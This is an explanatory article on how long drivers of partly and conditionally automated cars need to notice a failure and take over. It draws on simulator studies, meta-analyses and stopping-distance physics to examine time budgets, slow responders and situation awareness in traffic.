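# Human takeover from partly automated vehicles: how long drivers need to notice a failure and correct it at speed

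## What must happen between a failure and a safe correction, and how far the car travels meanwhile

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake themselves on a motorway while the driver stays responsible. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. It combines lane centring, which steers, with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a Virginia Tech review, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) put worldwide sales of Level 2 cars at 11.2 million in 2020 and say sales have grown since.

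A partly automated car may hold its speed as it approaches a stopped lorry, or follow a faded lane marking into a barrier, and the driver then has to take over. Whether the driver can prevent a crash depends on how long they need to respond and how much time they have before the collision. At 70 mph, the car travels 31.3 metres every second.

### Who watches the road, and when the clock starts

SAE International, an association of transport engineers, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2 and 3 differ more in the attention required of the user than in driving skill. In a one-page chart of the scale, SAE (2021) tells the user of a Level 2 feature, "You must constantly supervise". At Level 3, called conditional automation, the instruction is "When the feature requests, you must drive".

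*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the full standard published jointly by SAE and the standards body ISO, sets out which driving tasks belong to the car and which to the driver. A Level 2 car controls steering and speed but detects only some of the objects and events around it, so the driver must detect the rest. A Level 3 car does all the detecting itself within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, so the person may turn to a non-driving task like reading. When the car reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a visual, audible or vibrating signal to resume control. It must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" afterwards, though the standard gives no exact figure.

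A Level 2 driver has no such guarantee. The standard's example of a fault at the lower levels is a lane-keeping camera that stops working. The car shows a message and switches the feature off at the same moment, and the driver must steer immediately. Often there is no message. The ISO and SAE taxonomy uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, and excludes temporary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from the limits of the design. So a Level 2 car that never detects a parked fire engine, and drives at it without warning, may not have failed in the standard's sense. "Silent failure" is the more useful term here because it covers any fault or missed hazard that the driver isn't warned about.

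The level of automation determines when the time available to the driver begins. At Level 3, it normally begins with the takeover request, which is timestamped and audible. At Level 2, it begins with the critical event on the road, so any delay in noticing that event leaves the driver less time to respond. The standard defines roles by the design of the system, so a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver and remains responsible.

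The boundary is not always clear. The standard also expects the person in a Level 3 car to respond to the feel of the vehicle when a tyre blows out. In experiments, it can be unclear when to start timing the response. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) left out 16 records in which the request and the visible hazard came at different moments, because it was unclear which one the participants had responded to.

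Mean takeover times were 2.14 seconds in Level 2 experiments and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Supervising the car may not explain the whole difference, because the Level 3 experiments also tended to allow more time and give people more to do with their hands, and both slow the response. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2, and only 34 came from conditions without a takeover request, so researchers have mostly timed people responding to a signal.

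### From noticing to steady driving

In a takeover, the driver notices that something is wrong, looks at the road, understands the situation, chooses a response, gets hands and feet to the controls, makes a first input, and then brings the car back to steady driving. Some of these steps can be unnecessary. A Level 2 driver who is already watching the road with both hands on the wheel doesn't need to look up or reach for the wheel. But noticing the failure is harder at Level 2 than at Level 3, where a chime alerts the driver. The Level 2 driver has to notice that the car hasn't started braking when it should have. One of the few physical cues is looming, the growth of the obstacle's image on the eye.

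The steps also overlap. In the model that Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, proposed, a distracted driver's eyes, hands and feet start moving while the brain is still working out what is going on. From earlier experiments they gathered typical timings after a request:

- first glance at the road: under 1 second
- first contact with the steering wheel: 1.5 to 1.8 seconds
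- foot on the brake pedal: about 1.5 seconds

If thinking and moving happen at the same time, the slower of the two sets the takeover time. Zeeb and colleagues tested which is slower with 89 drivers in a moving-base simulator at the carmaker Daimler. The automated car followed an SUV at 120 km/h while the driver worked on a visually demanding task. After two gentle practice takeovers, the SUV swung out of the lane only 50 metres before a broken-down vehicle, and the automation asked the driver to take over. The researchers had grouped the drivers by how they divided their glances between road and task. Drivers with the riskiest glance patterns reacted late and more often did the wrong thing, but they got their hands and feet into position as quickly as the others. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that thinking, rather than movement, determines the takeover time.

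That conclusion probably has limits. Understanding may well be the bottleneck for a driver whose hands are free, but a driver holding a tablet may be delayed more by having to put it down. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added about 1.3 seconds on average in experiments that compared drivers with and without one. They also cite their own work, in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the signal.

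Most researchers measure takeover time from the request (or from the critical event, if there is no request) to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found two definitions of "the start of manual driving". Some researchers define it as the moment the driver puts hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, define it as the first conscious input, commonly a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. A driver who grabs the wheel at 1.5 seconds and turns it at 2.7 therefore has a takeover time of 1.5 seconds under the first definition and 2.7 seconds under the second.

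On either reading, the measured time ends before the car is under good control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) reported simulator results from 37 drivers on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. The automation switched itself off at fixed intervals in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away for 10 seconds or more. In both, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, during which a car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre. Until then they only wandered more than they would later, but a manoeuvre in the first few seconds comes when their control is poorest.

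Takeover quality has to be measured separately from response time, by collisions, lane departures, peak acceleration, or the closest approach to another vehicle. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which short deadlines or high mental workload led drivers to respond quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Their averages also leave out drivers who never responded, because those drivers have no takeover time.

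Takeover quality is also hard to measure. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and found no agreed standard among them. They describe a disagreement over the minimum time to collision (the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, at its lowest point). One group of researchers treated a larger minimum as a sign of a better takeover. Another objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. Abrupt braking is also not obviously safer when a lorry is close behind.

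### How much room stopping takes

The second quantity to compare is the time budget, which is the time from the request or critical event until the car would collide or reach some other limit if nobody acted. For a car moving at constant speed towards a stationary object, the budget is the distance to the object divided by the speed. The smallest budget that still allows a full stop can be calculated with basic physics.

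Call the speed *v*, the takeover time *t* and the braking deceleration *a*. Before the driver acts, the car covers *vt*. Under constant braking it then needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the total distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Dividing by *v* turns this into a time budget:

*d*/*v* = *t* + *v*/(2*a*).

The second term contains a 2 because a car's average speed while braking to a stop is half of *v*. The car takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, but covers the distance an unbraked car would cover in half that time.

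If *t* is 2.7 seconds, close to the 2.72-second average across the studies in the meta-analysis, and the driver brakes firmly on a dry road at 7 m/s², a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres before the driver does anything and another 70 metres under braking. Stopping therefore takes about 155 metres and requires a budget of about 4.9 seconds. The last column of the table gives the budget for swerving, discussed below.

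| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Smallest budget to stop | Smallest budget to swerve 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 48 m | 23 m | 71 m | 4.0 s | 3.7 s |
| 70 mph (31.3 m/s) | 85 m | 70 m | 154 m | 4.9 s | 3.7 s |
| 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) | 98 m | 93 m | 191 m | 5.3 s | 3.7 s |

The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it triples between 40 and 70 mph. The time budget grows by only about a second over the same range, because a faster car also covers more road each second. In all three rows, the takeover time is more than half of the budget.

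A driver who has slightly too little time to stop can still crash at high speed. If a driver at 70 mph has 4.0 seconds instead of the 4.9 needed to stop, about 41 metres remain after the 2.7-second takeover. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance still leaves the car travelling at roughly 45 mph when it hits. Under constant braking, a car loses more speed per metre as it slows, so the first 41 metres remove only about 25 mph, while the missing 29 metres would have removed the other 45.

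A car stops in a much shorter distance if it starts braking before the driver takes over. Zeeb and colleagues staged an emergency in which the automation braked gently, at 2.5 m/s², from the moment of the request. In the tightest condition, this left 4.9 seconds before impact. Those figures imply that the request came about 133 metres from the broken-down vehicle. A driver who took 2.7 seconds and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped with about two metres to spare. Without the gentle braking, the same driver would have hit the vehicle at around 80 km/h. In a silent failure, the car does not brake for the driver, because it has not detected anything to brake for.

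It can also lead drivers to wait too long. A driver who sees a stationary queue ahead may reasonably expect the car to deal with it, and the only sign that it won't is that it hasn't begun to brake. Suppose the car normally slows for stopped traffic at a steady 3.5 m/s². From 70 mph, it would start braking about 4.5 seconds from the queue. But a driver with a 2.7-second takeover time needs 4.9 seconds to stop, so one who responds only after the car fails to brake at the usual moment will be too late. If the car normally brakes more gently, at 2.5 m/s², it starts about 6.3 seconds from the queue, which leaves the driver a little over a second to suspect a failure before having to respond. Drivers who are already wary will need less than 2.7 seconds, so these figures are only a rough illustration. Still, they give some support to the demand in the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that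 any need for the driver to intervene must leave time for human perception and response.

Designers of Level 3 cars can leave time for a safe correction because the car determines when to request a takeover. Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. Using the budgets that earlier studies had recommended, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Physics sets the minimum buffer, which is 2.2 seconds for a full stop from 70 mph. The rest allows for slow drivers, clumsy inputs and comfort. How much to allow is unsettled, and Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time.

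### Steering instead

The driver may also be able to go round the obstacle. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a*, it moves a distance *y* = *at*²/2 in time *t*, so a sideways movement of *y* takes

√(2*y*/*a*).

The calculated time for a swerve does not depend on forward speed. At an assumed sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², moving 2 metres across, roughly the width of a car, takes 1 second at both 40 mph and 130 km/h. With the same 2.7 seconds beforehand, the swerve needs at least 3.7 seconds. At 70 mph that is 1.2 seconds less than stopping requires. The advantage disappears at about 31 mph, and below that speed braking takes less time.

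The 1-second figure understates how long a swerve takes, because at the end of that second the car is still moving sideways at 4 m/s. Cancelling that motion at the same rate takes another second and another 2 metres, so a driver who wanted to move over by a car's width ends up using a whole lane. That lane has to be free, and the driver has to know that it is, which requires situation awareness (perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what it will do next). Checking a mirror uses up some of the 1.2 seconds that steering was supposed to save. In the Daimler simulator, a convoy filled the left lane just as the obstacle appeared, so drivers could avoid the obstacle only by braking.

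Most of the other simplifications also understate what the driver needs. If braking force takes half a second to build up evenly, the driver loses about a quarter of a second, or 8 metres at 70 mph. Wet roads matter far more. With 4 m/s² of braking instead of 7, the stop from 70 mph needs 207 metres and a budget of 6.6 seconds. The driver needs less time if the vehicle ahead is moving, as it often is, because the closing speed then replaces *v* in the budget formula. Coming up at 70 mph behind a lorry doing a steady 50 mph, the driver needs a budget of only about 3.3 seconds to avoid contact, although that is a gap of just 30 metres.

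The formulas also leave out the car behind. If it follows one second back at the same speed and can brake equally hard, its driver has one second to react to the brake lights. The formulas also assume that the tyres keep their grip. Braking at 7 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² requires a combined 8.1 m/s², which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road and well beyond the limit on a wet one. A driver who brakes and swerves that hard, two or three seconds after looking up from a screen, may avoid the obstacle but lose control of the car.

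## Five or seven seconds of warning: the 2013 Munich experiment and the studies that followed

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and BMW tested how early an automated car has to call back a driver who has stopped watching the road. They gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds of warning. Many later experimenters copied parts of the design, including its thresholds for counting an input as deliberate, and 7 seconds became a common time budget in takeover research.

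### What drivers did with two more seconds

Thirty-two BMW employees, 27.6 years old on average, sat in a moving-base simulator while the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless the system asked them to take over, an arrangement that would now be called conditional automation. To keep their eyes occupied, they did a visual search task, half of them on a hand-held tablet and half on a screen in the centre console, with a score graph to keep them interested.

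After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right lane. The middle lane was otherwise free, so the driver could brake or steer around the crash. Half of the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash (167 metres) and half were 7 seconds away (233 metres). A separate group of employees drove the same route manually and heard no warning, but the crash came into view at the same two distances.

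Gold and colleagues discarded four of the automated drives because the driver had been paying extra attention to the scene, and four of the manual drives because of motion sickness or technical faults. That left 15 drivers with 5 seconds of warning, 13 with 7 seconds, and 13 driving manually. A year later, Gold and Bengler charted the glances and hand movements from the same experiment in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*. Liang and colleagues list the average times to the first deliberate input.

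| Average | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Time left after the first input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Peak acceleration after a takeover | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
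| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the longer budget looked up only 0.2 seconds later and touched the wheel 0.3 seconds later than those with the shorter one. They then took about 1.1 seconds to go from touching the wheel to using a control, compared with 0.6 seconds in the shorter-budget group. Most of the extra delay therefore went into looking and deciding, which fits the view of Zeeb and colleagues that thinking determines how quickly drivers take over. Drivers used about 0.8 of the two additional seconds before acting and had 1.2 left for the manoeuvre.

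At 120 km/h, a car braking firmly at 7 m/s² needs a stopping distance equal to 2.4 seconds of travel at that speed, so a driver given 5 seconds of warning had to be on the brake by about 2.6 seconds to stop in time. The average driver braked half a second before that deadline. But individual braking times in the 5-second group had a standard deviation of 0.34 seconds, and if they were normally distributed, roughly one driver in twenty would have braked too late to stop. With 7 seconds of warning, the deadline moves to 4.6 seconds, and only about one in a hundred would miss it.

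The quality of the takeovers is more worrying. Drivers braked more often when they had less time. They could have steered around the obstacle, so Gold and colleagues interpreted the braking as a way to gain time to think. Three drivers in the 5-second group were overwhelmed and either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so some drivers could have hit a car if one had been in their blind spot.

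Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less warning react faster but worse. The evidence that they react worse is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Peak acceleration was 6.8 m/s² in the 5-second group and 5.7 m/s² in the 7-second group, a difference well within what chance could produce with 28 drivers (p = 0.42). The comparison with manual driving provides much firmer evidence. Drivers taking over from the automation produced two to three times the acceleration of those already driving manually, a statistically significant difference at both warning times. Even the 7-second group handled the car more roughly than manual drivers with 5 seconds, although they had slightly more time left once they acted (4.1 seconds against about 3.8, excluding one manual driver who moved before the crash was visible). The experiment is therefore better evidence that 7 seconds is too short for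 a distracted driver to recover fully than that 7 seconds is safer than 5. Gold and Bengler drew a similar lesson, citing the experiment as support for warning times longer than 7 seconds.

### What 129 studies add

Twenty-eight drivers are too few to show how much the tablet, the tone or a practice run matters. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues drew on 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The shortest and longest times came from very different tasks. In one experiment, participants braked at a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, while participants given a 60-second countdown in another experiment took an average of 19.8 seconds.

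The standard deviation of the 520 averages is 1.45 seconds. Each average combines quick and slow drivers in a group, often of about 20 people, so the standard deviation describes how much experimental conditions differ, not how much drivers differ. Adding two standard deviations to the mean gives 5.6 seconds, but this does not show that nearly all drivers take over within that time. Estimating that would require the standard deviation within each condition.

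Zhang and colleagues analysed the averages in three ways, because each method has a weakness that another one covers.

First they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a hand-held device, and averaged the differences across experiments. Little else changes between such conditions, so the difference is probably due to the device. However, only 4 to 17 studies were available for any one comparison.

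Next they correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 averages. This uses far more data but doesn't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over after 2.66 seconds, while drivers who only had to hold their lane took 3.43. The drivers with a choice were faster because experimenters tended to stage those situations as emergencies, not because a harder choice makes people quicker.

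Finally they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of several features at once and accounts for the similarity between conditions from the same study. The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so each feature multiplies the time instead of adding to it. The baseline is a Level 3 driver who is busy with a visual task, has their hands free, and hears a takeover request in an urgent situation with no traffic to consider. The model predicts an average of 2.15 seconds for this driver.

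| Change | Average difference inside experiments | Change from the 2.15 s baseline in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low urgency instead of high) |
| Non-driving task on a hand-held device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not in the model |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | not in the model |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s (sound against no sound) |
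| Visual task, hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |

The two columns agree on direction but not always on size. In the model, holding a device multiplies the takeover time by 1.26. That adds about half a second to an urgent takeover and about 0.9 seconds to a relaxed one, so the 1.33 seconds may be too high for an emergency. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, a review of individual experiments by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, also concludes that hand-held devices seem to delay people more when there is less urgency. They seem to delay steering more than braking, as one would expect, because drivers steer with their hands and brake with their feet. The review describes a simulator study by Zeeb in which holding the tablet instead of reading it from a mount added about 0.55 seconds when drivers had to steer and 0.2 seconds when they had to brake.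 In the Munich experiment, the location of the screen made no significant difference, though with so few drivers a delay of half a second could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some evidence also comes from real roads. Marberger and colleagues used a car in which a hidden human simulated the automation, and asked drivers to take over in undemanding traffic. Drivers took 3.5 seconds to switch the automation off when they were playing Tetris on a mounted screen, 5.0 seconds when they were reading a printed magazine, and 5.1 seconds when they had turned round to search a bag on the back seat.

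### Practice and the type of alert

Practice makes drivers faster, which affects how to read the other results. Drivers took over a second faster the second time, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. Gold and Bengler presented the same two emergencies twice with a slightly different appearance, and drivers did better the second time on several measures. They recommended weighing this distortion against the larger samples needed if each person takes over only once. An average over repeated trials describes drivers who have just practiced. A car owner who gets a takeover request after three uneventful months is more like a participant in a first trial, but will probably do worse, since participants usually know that something is coming. Drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster.

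A takeover request also helps, but the 0.58 seconds probably understates its value, because the averages leave out drivers who never respond.

Comparisons between kinds of alert have the same problem. Among drivers who notice the signal, the type makes a modest difference. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds with a visual request alone, 2.23 with sound alone and 1.88 with a visual signal plus vibration. But people looking at another screen can miss a visual signal. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment on visual-only requests in which late detection raised the 95th percentile of reaction times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. Sound and vibration are useful mainly because they prevent such delays. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that sound saves an average of 1.41 seconds over a visual-only signal is based on five or fewer studies, so it is only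 a rough guide.

### Fast because hurried

Urgency has one of the largest effects on takeover time in the literature. Drivers took over in an average of 2.25 seconds when they faced an immediate risk of collision with a time budget of 8 seconds or less, or were told to react as fast as possible. The average was 3.03 seconds with a medium time budget or a less direct risk, and 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or the time budget was at least 15 seconds.

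Drivers probably take over sooner with less warning because they have more reason to hurry, not because they are more capable. Zhang and colleagues draw on the traffic psychologist Summala's distinction between drivers' ability to intervene quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with 15 seconds can check the mirrors, shift in the seat and finish a sentence before taking the wheel, while one with 4 seconds has to act at once, ready or not. Emergency takeover times measure how soon drivers can act under pressure, but they are very little evidence of whether drivers have understood the situation. In Munich, the hurried drivers braked a second earlier than the others, and Gold and colleagues saw the panicked stops in this group.

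Part of the pattern also comes from how takeover time is measured. In an experiment with a 4-second budget, nobody can record a useful takeover time of 6 seconds, because by then the car has crashed. Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 review of 25 studies found that average takeover times rose closely with the budget. Drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. But Huang and Pitts found almost the same takeover time with 4 seconds as with 7 (1.75 and 1.79 seconds), and drivers in an experiment by Clark and Feng were slightly faster with the longer budget.

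Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment with no emergency, in which drivers could resume control when it suited them. The median driver took 4.6 seconds with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when reading a printed magazine. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues reported in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that removing time pressure added 2.1 to 3.5 seconds to the median driver's time, depending on the task. Some of those drivers could surely have been quicker, but their times are a better guide to how people behave when a car gives them an ordinary, well-timed request. A designer who wants drivers to take over calmly has to allow for these longer times.

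### The slow tail

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin because most drivers who crash are not typical. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, since they cannot fall below zero but can reach 10 or 20 seconds.

Liang and colleagues tabulate a useful example from a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues. Older drivers were reading when the car asked them to take over, with sound and a visual signal, in light traffic and without urgency. Their average was 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, and this time the standard deviation does describe differences between drivers. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the tail can be worked out from the mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

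σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2.

With σ = 0.407 and μ = 1.383, about one driver in twenty would take longer than exp(μ + 1.645σ), or 7.8 seconds, and one in a hundred longer than exp(μ + 2.326σ), or 10.3 seconds. About 8% would still not have acted after 7 seconds, the usual time budget in laboratory studies. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for Level 3 cars, uses ten seconds. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 7.8 seconds travels 244 metres before starting to steer or brake.

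The log-normal curve is an assumption. It has the right general shape, but a typical experiment has only a few dozen drivers, too few to check the far tail, and an ordinary bell curve would put the 99% mark at 8.6 seconds. The situation was also not urgent, so the slow drivers may have been taking their time. In an emergency, response times would be shorter across the whole distribution, though they would perhaps shorten least for a driver who has not noticed the request.

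Takeover times also tend to vary more in conditions where the mean is longer, so whatever slows the average driver seems to slow the slowest drivers even more. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and the standard deviation. The Munich braking times show the same pattern on a small scale. The mean rose by half between the 5-second and 7-second groups, from 2.06 to 3.10 seconds, while the standard deviation nearly doubled.

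Age is not a very reliable predictor of takeover time. Younger readers in Li's experiment took 3.61 seconds, about 0.7 seconds less than older ones, but Körber and colleagues found no significant age difference in 2016. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect in six experiments, most of which compared people in their twenties or thirties with people of 60 or more. They suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reflexes by being cautious and taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

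### A different budget for each driver

If drivers vary this much, any fixed warning will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current situation and adds the buffer.

With their average buffer of 6.0 seconds, a driver whom the car expects to respond in 2 seconds would get 8 seconds of warning. One of Li's older readers, expected to take 4.3 seconds, would get 10.3. Even if that prediction is right on average, a reader among the slowest 5% might take 7.8 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds, just over the 2.2 that a full stop from 70 mph requires. A reader among the slowest 1% would have used all 10.3 seconds before touching a control. The buffer therefore has to cover errors in the prediction as well as the manoeuvre, and 6 seconds is too short for the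 largest errors.

The 6-second figure is also weakly supported, because it depends on the budgets that earlier researchers recommended. In 8 of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. For example, Gold and colleagues tested 5 and 7 seconds and recommended at least 7, while Wu and colleagues tested up to 15 and recommended 15. These recommendations partly reflect which budgets the researchers chose to test, and a researcher who had included 20 seconds might have recommended that.

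Liang and colleagues don't think a car should simply warn everyone very early. They describe an upside-down U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows past the driver's takeover time, reach a peak, and then get gradually worse. One reason they give is that drivers who get a very early request may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They also mention inefficiency and a poorer experience for the driver.

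The rising side of that curve has decent experimental support, but the falling side has much less. Liang and colleagues drew the curve as a qualitative sketch and say that it still needs testing. They count comfort as well as safety in a good outcome and expect safety to stay high after the peak, so most of the decline is in comfort. The studies they cite also disagree. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable, with little safety to gain beyond that, but Yin and Pan found that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The worry about false alarms is plausible, and frequent false alarms would be dangerous. That justifies running the experiment, but for now it is a weak reason to shorten warnings.

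### Can the car tell who is ready?

An adaptive time budget works only if the car can predict the takeover time before it issues the request. The car can easily sense some of the relevant facts, such as whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but others are harder to detect. Liang and colleagues describe signals of visual attention as consistently validated and ready for use in one passage, but rate them as only "emerging" in their comparison of sensors. They regard heart-rate and similar measurements as optional.

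Even after the model of Zhang and colleagues accounts for the level of automation, the alert, the task, the urgency and the traffic, a typical study's average takeover time still lies about 45% above or 30% below the prediction. An individual driver's time is much harder to predict than a group average.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) examined the driver's internal state more directly. In a simulator, 38 drivers took over after a spoken request because a pedestrian had stepped into the road or a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked a lane. Before the request, they were doing nothing, holding a conversation, or doing a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

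The type of hazard affected drivers' times far more than the task did. Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian hazard, and 6.5 seconds less with the vehicle. The estimated effects of conversation and the memory task were under half a second. These times exclude the driver's initial reaction because they start at the first touch of a control, and the simulator logged the car's movements only once a second. The margins of error on the task effects also reach about 2.4 seconds in either direction, so the tasks could still have caused a delay that would matter a great deal at 70 mph.

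The body signals were hard to interpret. Drivers showed fewer skin-conductance responses during the conversation and the memory task than when they had nothing to do, and they rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than doing nothing. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain, or that people neglected the assigned task to watch the road. Both explanations are reasonable, but a car using those signals would have to distinguish between them. The experiment compared averages between conditions and did not test whether any signal could predict how an individual driver would take over.

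If the hazard matters more than the driver's state, the car has to identify what is ahead before it can choose how much warning to give. That might be feasible for roadworks marked on a map. But a car that hasn't detected the parked lorry in front of it has no basis for that choice and issues no takeover request.

### Simulators, employees and expected emergencies

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators; only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who feel no danger may be in less of a hurry, which would make simulator times too long. Practice, anticipation and the knowledge of being watched have the opposite effect. Nobody can say with confidence what the net bias is, and Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of the effects they found more than the exact seconds. They also decline to name a safe time budget, because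 crashes may come from drivers slower than the 99.999th percentile, such as someone asleep at the wheel, and an experiment with 30 volunteers won't include such a driver.

The volunteers were not representative of drivers in general. The Munich sample consisted mostly of young employees of a carmaker, and many volunteers in university simulator studies are students. The volunteers had learned the sound of the takeover request in a practice drive, and they had used the automation for only a quarter of an hour, too short a time to become very bored or to develop the misplaced trust that can build up over months. Since researchers have mostly timed responses to a request, the results are of little use for predicting how drivers respond to failures that the car does not announce. The Munich drivers who swerved without looking over their shoulder avoided hitting another vehicle because the researchers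 had kept the space beside them free of traffic.

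## Knowing where the other cars are: experiments on takeover in traffic

The next lane was empty in the 2013 Munich experiment, but on a busy motorway it has cars in it, and a driver who has just looked up from a tablet doesn't know where they are. Researchers later measured how long drivers need to locate those cars, and what happens when drivers have to take over with traffic beside them.

### What a driver must know before changing lane

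The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three ascending levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h when it asks the driver to take over, because a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane 7 seconds ahead. In the next lane, a faster car is 40 metres behind. Perception means seeing the broken-down vehicle and, in the mirror, the other car. Comprehension means realising that the lane is blocked and that the other car is catching up. Projection means predicting where the other car will be when the driver changes lanes.

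The hard part is projecting where the other cars will be when the driver starts to steer. Suppose a driver doing 120 km/h glances quickly at a car 40 metres behind at the moment of the takeover request. That car would look much the same whether it was doing 120, 140 or 160 km/h, and 160 is legal on much of the German motorway network. If the driver starts to steer 3.5 seconds after the request, the gap will still be 40 metres if the other car is doing 120 km/h, but about 21 metres if it is doing 140 and about one metre if it is doing 160.

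The driver therefore needs to know the size of the gap, the closing speed and whether anything is in the blind spot. One look in a mirror can give a rough idea of the gap. Judging closing speed takes a longer look, or a second one, because the driver has to infer it from how the image changes. To check the blind spot, the driver has to turn away from the obstacle.

Assuming each look takes half a second to a second, two mirror checks and a glance over the shoulder take 1.5 to 3 seconds, during which the car covers 50 to 100 metres. Drivers also don't start these checks immediately. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, give average times from the 2013 Munich experiment of 0.5 seconds for the eyes to leave the tablet or screen and about 3 seconds for the mirror scan.

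### Rebuilding the scene from memory

Lu and colleagues studied how awareness of surrounding traffic grows with viewing time, without having participants drive. They showed 34 people from an engineering university animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane at about 100 km/h, with the mirrors in view. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. When the screen went black, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed. Two groups watched clips that started at different moments but ended at the same one, so both had to reconstruct the same final scene.

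People worked out which lane each car was in within about 3 seconds, probably because there were only three lanes to choose from. They got better at counting the cars up to about 7 seconds, and at placing them along the road up to about 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can track them. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors at first, then looked mostly at the road.

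The 7-second figure is somewhat uncertain because participants still counted somewhat better after 20 seconds than after 7, though the difference fell just short of the strict significance threshold that Lu and colleagues used for multiple comparisons. Counting had more clearly stopped improving by 9 seconds.

The 20-second figure for speed probably overstates how long a driver needs to spot a dangerous car. The other cars in the clips were all travelling within 9 km/h of the viewer's speed. A car 40 metres behind and 4.5 km/h faster looks only about 3% bigger after one second, while a car 20 km/h faster looks 16% bigger. Participants also had to judge every car, including those that wouldn't matter for a lane change.

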